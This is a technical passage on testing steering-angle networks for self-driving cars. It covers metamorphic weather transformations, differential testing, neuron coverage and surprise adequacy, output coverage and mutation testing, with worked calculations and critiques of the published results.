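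Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog or rain because they thought neither changed the correct angle. Fog might have failed the filter. In the retraining experiment, fog raised Epoch's error from 0.10 to 0.18, an increase of 0.08, while the filter's limit was 0.03. Fog should leave the correct angle almost unchanged, so this suggests a fault in the filter rather than in the fog test.

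The images from the greedy search also bypassed the filter, which is more worrying in their case. If the reported failures come from the 864 images that the search produced for Rambo, 77% of those images broke the rule. Some had probably gone through several shifts, rotations or enlargements, which makes it hard to say what steering angle a driver would choose.

### Generated snow and rain

DeepRoad (Zhang et al.) argues that DeepTest's weather looks artificial. The fog resembles a dimmed image mixed with smoke, and the rain consists of lines drawn over a sharp scene, although a wet camera would blur it. An error on such an image might reflect the poor imitation rather than a weakness that matters in real rain.

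DeepRoad instead learns from video how to add snow or rain to a road scene. One network, an encoder, compresses a dry scene into a list of numbers that should describe it regardless of weather. Another, a generator, turns those numbers into a snowy image. A third network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the third network classifies as real. This arrangement is a generative adversarial network (GAN). The training images do not have to show the same road in both dry and bad weather, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues could combine Udacity recordings with 1,000 images of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube.

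DeepRoad compares the output on the generated image with the output on the original, so it needs no labels. The table shows how many images changed the output by more than each limit. Autumn and Rwightman are two more networks from the Udacity challenge.

| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
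| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 40 degrees does not remove any of Autumn's failures in rain, so every output that changed by more than 10 degrees also changed by more than 40. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it uses no information from earlier images, but they also say it first computes optical flow, which measures movement between images. If the generator renders rain differently in each image, the flow calculation may register the changing rain as movement. The failures would then come from inconsistency between generated images, a problem that real rain might not cause to the same degree.

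Rwightman's outputs changed least, although it ranked below Autumn and Chauffeur in the challenge. DeepRoad doesn't use the labels, so it measured Rwightman's consistency but not its accuracy. The limits in degrees depend on how the tester converts the Udacity labels, whose unit is disputed.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues checked the generated images only by eye and found that they looked like the YouTube scenes and preserved the shapes of roads and trees. This check is hard to repeat for thousands of images, and a generator can bend a road slightly without making the image look unrealistic.

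### Checking that the road has kept its shape

Later researchers replaced GANs with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text description. These models can add a forest, a desert or a dust storm, but they can also make unintended changes to the road, such as widening it or adding a junction. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore added an automatic check in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. A separate network marks the road pixels in the original and generated images. The program then scores how well the two road shapes match on a scale from 0 to 1, and discards the generated image if the score is below 0.9.

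To test this check, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report an error of 3%, meaning that the check wrongly accepted 3 of the 87 images. Two other shares are more useful to a tester: the check accepted 13% of the 23 images in which people saw a different road, and 6% of the 51 images it accepted showed a different road.

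The check may also be too coarse for numerical outputs. Baresi and colleagues chose the limit of 0.9 by comparing images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. A limit that separates a left turn from a straight road may still accept a bend that has become slightly sharper. If the tolerance is 5 degrees at the steering wheel, the check has to detect any change in the road that alters the correct angle by that much.

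The road's shape does not fully determine the steering angle either. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow because a slippery road may need different steering even if its shape is the same. But they kept "winter", and a diffusion model may well add snow to a winter scene.

Their results also suggest that less realistic images produce more failures. They placed the generated images inside a driving simulator and counted how often the car left its lane. In the conditions least like the training data, a network using NVIDIA's design left the lane 66 times with images edited by text instruction and 7 times when the diffusion model repainted the surroundings but left the road pixels untouched. People rated the text-edited images as less realistic, so some of the additional failures may be poor evidence of how the network would drive in real conditions.

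Snow returns in a later experiment. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL to change the background, add snow or narrow the lane. In each case, they required the output to stay within a tolerance of the original. They then used broken relations as warnings of a crash in recordings from Udacity's driving simulator, and compared the results with warnings from DeepRoad:

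| Method | Crashes with a warning | Crashes missed | False warnings | Normal cases without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added snow | 141 | 55 | 72 | 408 |
| DeepRoad | 44 | 152 | 250 | 3,651 |

Adding snow gave a warning for 72% of crashes, against 22% for DeepRoad, but it also gave false warnings in 15% of normal cases, against 6% for DeepRoad. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique also emphasise that 66% of the snow method's warnings were correct, against 15% of DeepRoad's, but this comparison is unfair because the snow method was tested on only 480 normal cases and DeepRoad on 3,901. With 3,901 normal cases and the same rate of false warnings, the snow method would have produced about 585 false warnings, and only 19% of its warnings would have been correct.

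*AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive the relations from traffic rules. A generated test is valid only if it passes all three checks. If a rule requires the car to continue as before, both speed and steering must stay close to their original values. If a rule requires a turn, the steering angle only has to fall within a range in the right direction, which suits a scene with no single correct angle. The system takes the median output over several images so that one stray angle does not decide the result. Its training data combine Udacity images with another dataset and give steering angles in radians, which is consistent with reading the Udacity labels as radians.

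### Disagreement between networks

Differential testing avoids the question of whether an alteration preserves the correct angle, because every network receives the same altered image. Pei and colleagues used this idea in DeepXplore. The program starts from an image on which all the networks agree, selects one network j at random, and changes the image in small steps to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − w₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + w₂ × fₙ(x)

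The sum runs over every network except j. Fₖ(x)[c] is the score that network k gives to the original class c, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Increasing the total keeps the other networks on class c, pushes network j away from it, and raises neuron coverage. The program stops when the networks return different classes. To keep the images plausible, Pei and colleagues allow only changes such as making the whole image brighter or darker, or covering parts of it with black rectangles.

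A steering network has no class score to put into this formula. A tester can use the angle instead, searching for an input that lowers one network's angle and raises the others', but then has to decide how far apart the angles must be to count as a disagreement. Pei and colleagues describe disagreement in steering as one car turning left while others turn right, and state no minimum difference. Taken literally, this counts outputs of −0.01 and +0.01 as a disagreement, though they are only about 1 degree apart at the steering wheel, but not outputs of 0.1 and 1.5, which are 80 degrees apart.

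Starting from 2,000 images for each of three steering networks, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements. In one example, a network correctly steered left but then steered right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Without a minimum difference between outputs, the totals do not show how many disagreements were this serious.

As in metamorphic testing, two outputs that differ by more than 2τ cannot both lie within τ of the same correct angle. But at a fork in the road, two networks can choose different branches and both be right.

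Differential testing also misses any error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider shared errors unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. That argument is weak for their own steering experiment, which used three variants of one NVIDIA design trained on the same recordings. If the training data led all three to steer straight ahead at a fork, their outputs would agree and the test would miss the error.

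*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) pairs a main system with a second, independently trained one and refers their disagreements to a person. This reduced the error rate from 8.0% to 2.8% in an image-classification test, and the paper also applies the method to real driving data. Comparing the two outputs cannot show which, if either, is correct, so the person decides, but only when the systems disagree.

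*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) combines the two techniques. Several of its relations require the steering to stay the same when a detail of the traffic scene changes. One requires a car that is avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way if the tester moves the car. But a car that starts closer to the obstacle may have to turn more sharply, so breaking this relation is not necessarily an error.

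## Coverage measures and what they miss in continuous outputs

DeepTest keeps an altered image when it raises neuron coverage, so its search is useful only if raising coverage leads to steering errors. Coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where testers measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so counting lines is pointless. Researchers instead measure how widely a test set exercises the network's activations, the values that its neurons output.

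Some of these criteria need only the activations, while others also need classes, which a continuous-output network does not have:

| Criterion | What it requires | Usable on a steering network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Activations and a threshold | Yes |
| k-multisection and boundary coverage | Activations and each neuron's range on the training data | Yes |
| Likelihood-based and Mahalanobis surprise | Activations on the training data | Yes |
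| Distance-based surprise | Activations on the training data and a predicted class | No |
| Latent space class dispersion | The average activations of each class | No |

### Counting active neurons

Written as a formula, the neuron coverage of a test set X at a threshold t is

NC(X) = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one input in X) / (all neurons)

Suppose a network has four neurons. Image A produces activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, and image B produces 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. With a threshold of 0.2, A covers the first and third neurons and B covers only the third, so together the two images cover two of the four neurons, or 50%.

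Tian and colleagues scaled each activation by the outputs of its layer, then applied this threshold of 0.2. A convolutional filter produces a grid of values, one for each position in the image, so they averaged the grid and counted the filter as one neuron.

Neuron coverage can change greatly with how neurons are counted and which activation threshold is used. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) and *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) both examine DAVE-2, an NVIDIA-style steering network published with DeepXplore. The first paper counts 1,560 neurons in it and the second counts 82,669, probably because the second treats every position of a filter as a separate neuron. At a threshold of 0.5, the first reports 80% coverage and the second 2.5%, though part of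 this gap comes from the test sets, which had 5,614 and 100 images respectively. In the second paper, coverage falls from 78% at a threshold of 0 to 0.7% at 0.75.

Neuron coverage can also be too easy to satisfy. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a handful of training inputs can reach 100%. In the DeepTest experiments, 100 unaltered images covered 97% of the neurons in one of Rambo's three convolutional networks, so further tests could raise coverage by only about three percentage points.

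k-multisection coverage is stricter. For each neuron, the tester records the lowest and highest activation on the training data and divides this range into k equal sections:

KMNC(X) = (sections that X reaches) / (k × number of neurons)

If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and that range is split into k = 5 equal sections, activations of 1, 1.5 and 9 reach only the first and last sections, so the neuron's coverage is 2/5. A single image reaches at most one section per neuron, so it covers at most 1/k of the sections.

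Boundary coverage counts two regions outside each neuron's training range, one below the minimum and one above the maximum. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the region above. In Kim and colleagues' results for DAVE-2, boundary coverage is always half of strong neuron activation coverage, to within rounding. This would happen if no neuron's output ever fell below its training minimum, for example because the neurons cannot output less than 0. In that case, boundary coverage adds no information beyond strong neuron activation coverage.

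### Measuring how unusual an input is

Surprise adequacy, which Kim and colleagues introduced, measures how much an input's activations differ from those seen in training. It starts from the activation trace α(x), the list of activations that input x produces. Kim and colleagues argue that a good test set should range from familiar inputs to very surprising ones, but not so surprising that they are irrelevant to the task.

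Distance-based surprise is the ratio described earlier, computed on activation traces:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖

Here a is the nearest training input with the same predicted class as x, and b is the nearest neighbour of a in any other class. Without a predicted class, a and b are undefined, so Kim and colleagues compute the measure only for classifiers.

Dividing the angles into classes would make the formula computable but unreliable. Suppose the cut-off between "straight" and "left" is 8.6 degrees, and the label moves from 8.5 to 8.7 degrees between two consecutive video frames. The frames are almost identical but fall into different classes, so the denominator is close to zero, and an ordinary image of a gentle bend can appear extremely surprising.

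Likelihood-based surprise avoids classes. It estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new trace:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

The sum runs over the n training inputs, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two traces are equal. Suppose there is one neuron with training activations of 0, 1 and 2, and K has a standard deviation of 0.5. A new activation of 1 has a surprise of about 1.1, and an activation of 4 has one of about 9.3.

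For a classifier, Kim and colleagues compare each input only with training inputs of the same predicted class. For a steering network, they have to use the whole training set, which loses some information. An image of a straight road is not surprising compared with all the training images, even if the network turns the wheel 60 degrees. A tester could recover part of this information by comparing the image only with training images for which the network's output was, for example, between 55 and 65 degrees.

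The calculation takes too much computation to run on all neurons at once, so the tester has to choose a layer. For DAVE-2, Kim and colleagues chose "block1_conv2", apparently the second convolutional layer. Activations in such an early layer reflect simple visual patterns more than the steering decision.

The Mahalanobis variant is cheaper because it replaces the individual training traces with their average μ and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together:

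MDSA(x) = √((α(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α(x) − μ))

If one neuron typically varies by 1 and another, independent of it, by 10, an input that is 5 above average on both has a surprise of √(5² + 0.5²), or 5.02. Nearly all of this comes from the first neuron, for which a difference of 5 is unusual. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) computes the measure per class for classifiers, but the formula works without classes.

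However, treating all the training data as one group can hide unusual steering inputs. If left and right bends produce two separate clusters of traces, the average trace lies between them, perhaps where there is no training data. An input with that average trace has a Mahalanobis surprise of 0, although its likelihood-based surprise is high.

To turn either measure into a coverage figure, the tester divides a range of surprise values into intervals, called buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. The tester chooses the range by hand. For likelihood-based surprise on the same layer of Chauffeur, Kim and colleagues used a range of 0 to 5 in 2018 and −70 to 0 in 2023. The ranges do not overlap, so the two coverage figures cannot be compared.

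### Results for two steering networks

Kim and colleagues tested DAVE-2 first on the 5,614 original Udacity test images and then added images from DeepXplore, 700 at a time. The table shows coverage in percent:

| Test set | Neuron | k-multisection | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 79.55 | 33.53 | 1.03 | 30 |
| Plus images with one black rectangle | 80.26 | 35.15 | 10.58 | 42 |
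| Plus images with several black rectangles | 80.45 | 35.91 | 10.64 | 42 |
| Plus images with changed lighting | 83.14 | 37.94 | 13.21 | 76 |

Surprise coverage rose most, from 30% to 76%. For Chauffeur, three batches of 1,000 images from DeepTest's transformations raised surprise coverage from 48.9% to 58.4%, but neuron coverage only from 22.1% to 22.8%.

Adding images can never lower any of these figures, so the increases prove little. The results show that surprise coverage is highly sensitive to lighting and that neuron coverage hardly responds to any change. They don't show whether the newly covered buckets contained more steering errors.

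The evidence that surprising inputs cause errors comes from classifiers of digits and objects, whose accuracy fell as surprise rose. For the steering networks, Kim and colleagues compared images by eye and found that those with higher surprise tended to be harder to recognise. But in 2023 Kim and colleagues also found high surprise in some images that had barely changed apart from a brownish tinge, and an unusual colour can raise surprise without affecting the steering.

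### DeepConcolic supports only classifiers

DeepConcolic is a tool that generates images to raise coverage. As Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, it works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a neuron that no test has activated, and an existing test image.
2. Compute a small change to the image that should activate the neuron.
3. Reject the new image if it differs too much from the original.
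4. Compare the predicted classes of the two images, and report a failure if they differ.

In one example with a classifier of clothing images, 100 rounds raised neuron coverage from 36% to 57%. They produced 92 new images, and the classifier got only four of them wrong.

Step 4 requires a class, so the tool does not support continuous outputs. Berthier and colleagues suggest replacing it with interval bounds on the output error. An output would pass if

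−a ≤ N(x′) − y ≤ b

where N(x′) is the output on the new image, y is the label, and a and b are the largest acceptable errors on each side.

This would give DeepConcolic a usable test oracle, but the search in steps 1 and 2 would still target inactive neurons rather than large steering errors. Some of the tool's other criteria relate more directly to the output. Sign-sign coverage, which Sun and colleagues proposed, requires two inputs between which one neuron switches on or off, the others in its layer do not, and a chosen neuron in the next layer switches as a result. Sun and colleagues also let the tester define a change by its size, as |u(x₁) − u(x₂)| ≥ d, where u is the neuron's value before its activation function. If u were the steering angle and d the tolerance, the criterion would require pairs of images between which one hidden neuron changes the steering angle by at least the tolerance.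 Sun and colleagues demonstrated their criteria on classifiers, so the value of this adaptation for steering is unknown.

### Doubling the last layer

A simple change to a network shows what coverage of the hidden layers, all those before the output, cannot detect. A steering network computes its angle from the last hidden layer's activations h₁ to hₘ:

N(x) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ + b

Doubling every weight w and the constant b, called the bias, changes the output to 2 × N(x), so the car turns the wheel twice as far in every bend. The hidden activations stay the same, so any coverage or surprise measure computed from them does too.

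The same change is harmless in a classifier if we consider only the predicted class. In the earlier example, the raw scores for left, straight and right were 1, 3 and 0.5. Doubling them gives 2, 6 and 1, which raises the softmax score for "straight" from 0.82 to 0.98. The classifier appears more confident, but it still predicts "straight".

In the steering network, a correct angle of 25 degrees becomes 50. With the steering ratio of 20 and the wheelbase of 2.85 metres used earlier, the extra 25 degrees would put the car 3.4 metres off its path after 30 metres.

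Coverage is meant to ensure that the test set contains inputs on which the oracle can detect errors, but hidden-layer coverage does not ensure this. Suppose the original network was always right and the tolerance is 5 degrees. If the label is 4 degrees, the doubled network returns 8, which is within the tolerance. A thousand images of nearly straight roads in varied light and weather could therefore produce high coverage and no failures. Ten images of sharp bends would reveal the fault, even if they activated fewer neurons.

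Hidden-layer coverage can miss similar faults in classifiers. If a programmer swaps the output weights of two classes, the classifier confuses them, but the hidden activations stay the same, so coverage does too. Testers usually include a few images of every class, so they will notice the error. A steering network has no list of classes to check against, so a tester can more easily overlook the need for sharp bends as well as straight roads.

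### Does coverage track the steering angle?

Tian and colleagues justified DeepTest's search by comparing each image's neuron coverage with its predicted steering angle. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the image with the higher coverage always has the larger angle, −1 if it always has the smaller one, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

| Network | Rank correlation between coverage and angle |
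|---|---|
| Chauffeur | −0.10 |
| Rambo | −0.11 |
| Epoch | 0.78 |

All three are statistically significant (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). Tian and colleagues conclude that coverage approximates the diversity of inputs and outputs well, and so is suitable for guiding test generation.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this large if coverage and angle were unrelated. It doesn't measure how strong the relationship is, because with enough images even a tiny correlation becomes significant. A correlation of 0.10 reaches this p-value with about 6,700 independent images. The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, about 1% for Chauffeur and Rambo and 61% for Epoch. The p-values are also too small, because consecutive video frames are not independent.

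The sign of the correlation matters because a tester needs to know which images tend to have high coverage. It is not entirely clear whether this comparison used signed angles. If it did, with left turns positive, Epoch's 0.78 means that coverage is higher in left turns. But a separate comparison of left and right turns found slightly higher coverage in right turns for Epoch, and Chauffeur's results conflict in the same way. Tian and colleagues therefore probably used the size of the angle. If so, a tester who selected images with high coverage would tend to get sharp turns for Epoch, but slightly gentler ones for Chauffeur and Rambo.

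Even a consistently high correlation would not show that coverage measures diversity. DeepTest assumes that a network behaves similarly on all images with similar coverage, but two images can each activate half of the neurons and have no active neurons in common. This comparison also did not involve steering errors.

Coverage can also favour images with doubtful labels. In the convolutional part of Chauffeur, rotation raised coverage most (by 134%), followed by shear (113%), translation (99%), contrast (80%) and brightness (67%). The first three are also the most likely to change the correct steering angle.

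### Does raising coverage produce better tests?

Harel-Canada and colleagues directly tested the assumption behind coverage-guided search. They modified two standard attacks, CW (Carlini-Wagner) and PGD (projected gradient descent), which make small changes to an image to cause an error. They added a term to each attack that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons, which usually raises neuron coverage. They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, so they could compare each set's coverage with its share of successful attacks.

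Only 2 of 64 correlations between coverage and attack success were strongly positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the predictions more concentrated on a few classes.

Six of the eight networks were classifiers. The other two, DAVE-2 and a variant called DAVE2-N, output steering angles. They account for 16 of the 64 correlations, and neither of the strongly positive ones. Four of the 16 have no value, probably because attack success did not vary between those test sets. The other 12, for different coverage thresholds t, are:

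| Network and attack | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, CW | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| DAVE-2, PGD | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.34 |
| DAVE2-N, PGD | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Most of these correlations are weak, and none supports using coverage to find steering errors. But they provide little evidence about whether coverage helps to find large errors, because the experiment can count very small changes in steering angle as errors. To use one measure for all the networks, Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the steering angles from −25 to 25 degrees into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and treated each as a class. A change from 0.9 to 1.1 degrees therefore counts as a successful attack, just like a change from 0.9 to 20.

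Defenders of coverage can also argue that some of the negative correlation may come from the design of the search rather than from coverage itself. An attack that must also spread activity among neurons has less freedom to cause errors, and average success fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and warn against making coverage the objective when generating tests, but they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. A tester could still use low coverage as a sign that a test set is too uniform.

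The most favourable recent evidence for coverage measures comes from fuzzing, which repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that raise coverage. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven coverage criteria on four image-classification datasets. They retrained each network on the errors fuzzing had found, then tested it on unseen altered images. Accuracy on these images rose by an average of 78 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.4 points.

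All seven criteria led to similar gains, so the alterations and the retraining may matter more than the choice of criterion. Running times differed much more. Fuzzing took about two and a half hours with likelihood-based or Mahalanobis surprise coverage, about 19 hours with neuron coverage and more than 52 hours with k-multisection coverage. The fastest criterion, latent space class dispersion, needs class averages, so it can't be used for steering. All the networks in the comparison were classifiers, so whether the results carry over to continuous outputs remains to be tested. If they do, a tester would have little reason to choose neuron coverage over the two surprise measures.

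*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists two basic questions as still open: how coverage of a network's internal structure relates to the goals of testing, and whether the methods work across different tasks and networks.

### Covering the outputs

A more direct approach is to check whether the test set includes the full range of outputs that the network must produce. The tester divides that range into intervals and computes

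output coverage = (intervals that contain at least one test) / (all intervals)

If the Udacity labels are in radians, they run from about −117 to 109 degrees, so 23 intervals of 10 degrees, from −120 to 110, cover them. At least 70% of the images fall into the two intervals on either side of zero. A large random sample can therefore contain few sharp turns, and this measure shows which ones are missing.

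Assigning images to intervals by label is safer than assigning them by the network's output. If the labels in a test set reach only 30 degrees, the doubled network returns angles of up to 60, and coverage based on outputs would be wider because of the fault. Applying k-multisection coverage to the output neuron does not solve this problem, because if the tester remeasures the neuron's range after the doubling, the range doubles too and the coverage stays the same. With intervals based on labels, one image from a bend of 10 to 20 degrees is enough to reveal the doubling at a tolerance of 5 degrees, provided the original network was accurate there.

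Counting occupied intervals does not show how evenly the tests are distributed among them. Harel-Canada and colleagues measure this with Pielou's evenness, which comes from ecology:

J = −(Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ) / log S

where pᵢ is the share of predictions in class i and S is the number of classes. A tester can apply the formula to labels instead. With 70% of the labels "straight", 15% "left" and 15% "right", J is 0.75, while three equal shares would give 1. A set that represents ordinary driving will usually be uneven, so a tester may want one set that reflects how often each angle occurs and another that includes enough sharp turns.

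For TaxiNet, the tester can use a grid because the network has only two outputs. If the tester divides distance, from −10 to 10 metres, into 1-metre intervals and heading, from −30 to 30 degrees, into 5-degree intervals, the grid has 240 cells. The simulator can place the aircraft in each cell and supply the exact label. The cells include rare cases that separate checks of distance and heading could miss, such as an aircraft far to the left of the centre line and pointing further left.

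### Covering features that people can interpret

Output coverage does not distinguish between a dry bend at noon and a wet one at night if both need the same steering angle. DeepHyperion, a test generator that Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues presented in 2021, instead covers features of the input or of the system's behaviour. One of its examples is a steering network that drives on generated roads in a simulator, where the features can be the number of bends, the sharpness of the tightest bend or how much the steering angle varies along the road.

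The tester chooses features and divides each into ranges. Two features form a grid, the feature map, in which each cell might stand for roads with, say, three bends and a tightest radius of 40 to 50 metres. DeepHyperion fills the map in four steps:

1. Generate some roads, drive them in the simulator and place each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Choose a road from an occupied cell and alter it slightly.
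3. Drive the new road and find its cell. Keep it if the cell is empty or if the car came closer to leaving its lane than on the road already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the time runs out.

This method, called illumination search, looks for the most difficult road in every cell rather than the most difficult road overall. The map shows the tester where failures occur, for example only on roads with several tight bends. The tester can use this to decide what to test next or which training data to add, while a report that neuron 812 was inactive offers no comparable guidance.

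An empty cell is harder to interpret because it may be a combination that the search failed to reach or one that cannot exist, such as a road with ten bends and almost no variation in steering. The map also depends on the chosen features, so one based on the number and sharpness of bends doesn't measure coverage of fog. Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and five give 100,000, and every test requires a simulated drive.

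## Judging a test set by deliberately faulty networks

Doubling the weights of a steering network's last layer makes the car turn the wheel twice as far but leaves hidden-layer coverage unchanged. Mutation testing measures more directly whether a test set would reveal such a fault. The tester makes faulty versions of the network, called mutants, and runs the test set on the mutants and the original. If a mutant's results differ enough from the original's, the test set detects, or "kills", the mutant. In its simplest form, the mutation score is the share of mutants that the test set detects. The method assumes that a test set that detects many seeded faults will also detect real ones.

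A tester can introduce the fault before training, for example by deleting half of the training images and then training a network on the rest. The tester can instead change the weights of a trained network, as in the doubling example. This takes much less computation because it requires no further training.

### Why a changed output is not enough

In ordinary software, one test that gives a different result is enough to detect a mutant. This rule fails for neural networks because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights. Two networks trained by the same program on the same images might return 10.31 and 10.34 degrees for the same bend. Under the ordinary rule, the second network would count as a detected mutant, although it has no fault.

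With continuous outputs, the original and faulty networks differ at least slightly on nearly every image, so almost any test set would get a perfect score if any difference counted as detecting the fault. The problem is milder for classifiers, since both networks would probably return the same label, such as "left".

DeepMutation, an early mutation tool, counts the classes in which the original network correctly classifies at least one image that the mutant misclassifies. This score needs classes, so it does not apply to networks that predict steering angles. A tolerance for error could replace the classes, but the score would still be affected by randomness in training. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems* that a network can handle an input correctly after one training run and incorrectly after the next.

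### Comparing groups of networks

Jahangirova and Tonella therefore compare several copies of the original with several copies of the mutant. For a steering network, the rule works as follows:

1. Train n copies of the original and n copies of the mutant.
2. Compute the MSE of each copy on the test set.
3. Check that the difference between the two groups is statistically significant, usually p < 0.05.
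4. Check that the difference is also large compared with the variation between copies.

Step 4 uses an effect size named Cohen's d:

d = (average MSE of the mutant − average MSE of the original) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the MSE among copies of the same network, pooled over both groups. A common requirement is d ≥ 0.5.

Here are five invented MSE values for an original and two mutants, in square radians at the steering wheel:

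| Copy | Original | Mutant A | Mutant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Average | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.013 |

The standard deviation is about 0.0016 in every column. Mutant A has an effect size of 1.9, and a t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, gives p = 0.017, so the test set detects it. Mutant B has an effect size of 0.63 but a p-value of 0.35, so the test set does not detect it. A tester who had trained only the third copy of each network would have concluded that both mutants were better than the original.

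The number of copies determines how small a difference the rule can detect. With a t-test and five copies on each side, the effect size must exceed about 1.46 to be significant. With 20 copies, it must exceed 0.64. The separate requirement of 0.5 therefore has no effect below about 32 copies.

For continuous outputs, Jahangirova and Tonella originally compared the output values themselves, which avoids choosing a tolerance. But comparing average outputs can miss the doubled network. If left and right bends balance, the average angle is zero before and after doubling. MSE does not have this problem because squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling.

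Detecting a mutant is also easier than finding a real fault. In the example, the average MSE corresponds to an error of 6.3 degrees for the original and 7.0 degrees for mutant A. The tester can detect this difference by comparing the mutant with the original. With a real fault, the tester has only the faulty network, and an error of 7.0 degrees may look normal.

Suppose all the test images show straight roads with a label of 0, and the original network has an RMSE of 1.8 degrees. Doubling the network's outputs raises the RMSE to 3.6 degrees and quadruples the MSE. The statistical rule would probably detect this mutant, although most outputs would still be within a tolerance of 5 degrees. A high mutation score therefore does not guarantee that the test set contains the sharp bends where the fault is dangerous.

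### DeepCrime bases its mutants on real faults

*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) derives 35 types of mutation from three collections of real faults in neural-network programs. The tool implements 24 of them, including wrong labels, missing training data, a lower learning rate and a different activation function. It trains 20 copies of each network by default. The experiments cover five systems, including a steering network and one that estimates the direction of a person's gaze.

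Some of these mutations need classes even when the output is continuous. To assign wrong labels, DeepCrime divides the labels into three groups, with cut-offs one standard deviation on either side of zero. One standard deviation of the Udacity labels is about 0.27, or 15 degrees at the steering wheel if the unit is radians.

A mutation such as deleting training data also has a strength, from a small percentage to almost everything. DeepCrime first tests the strongest version, then repeatedly halves the range to find the weakest version that the test set detects. It does the same with the training set, which serves as a reference because the network should be most sensitive to the data it learned from. The mutation score for one type of mutation is

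score = (versions detected by both the test set and the training set) / (versions detected by the training set)

In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the training set detects deletions of 5% or more of the data, while the test set detects only deletions of 25% or more. The largest possible deletion is 99%, so the test set's score for this type of mutation is (99 − 25) / (99 − 5), or 0.79. The overall score is the average over all types of mutation.

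Humbatova and colleagues report that most of DeepCrime's mutants were detectable but not trivial. The tool also distinguished strong test sets from weak ones better than DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters trained networks. For networks with continuous outputs, the researchers made the weak test sets by removing images with a low average error or little variation between copies of the original network.

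This way of weakening a test set favours the statistical rule. Images on which the copies already disagree increase the standard deviation in the denominator of d, while stable images make small changes visible. Removing the stable images is therefore almost certain to lower the score. The experiment confirms that the score depends on stable images but does not show that the weaker sets would miss more real faults.

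### Mutants that no test can detect

Some mutants behave like the original on every input. These equivalent mutants lower the score unfairly, because no test could detect them. DeepCrime treats a mutant as probably equivalent if even the training set does not detect it.

This filter can also discard harmful mutants. Removing regularisation, a technique that discourages a network from memorising its training data, may leave the error on the training images unchanged or even reduce it, yet the mutant could steer badly on new roads. The mutation score counts only mutants that the training set detects, so a test set that reveals this fault does not score higher for doing so.

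### DeepMetis generates images to detect the remaining mutants

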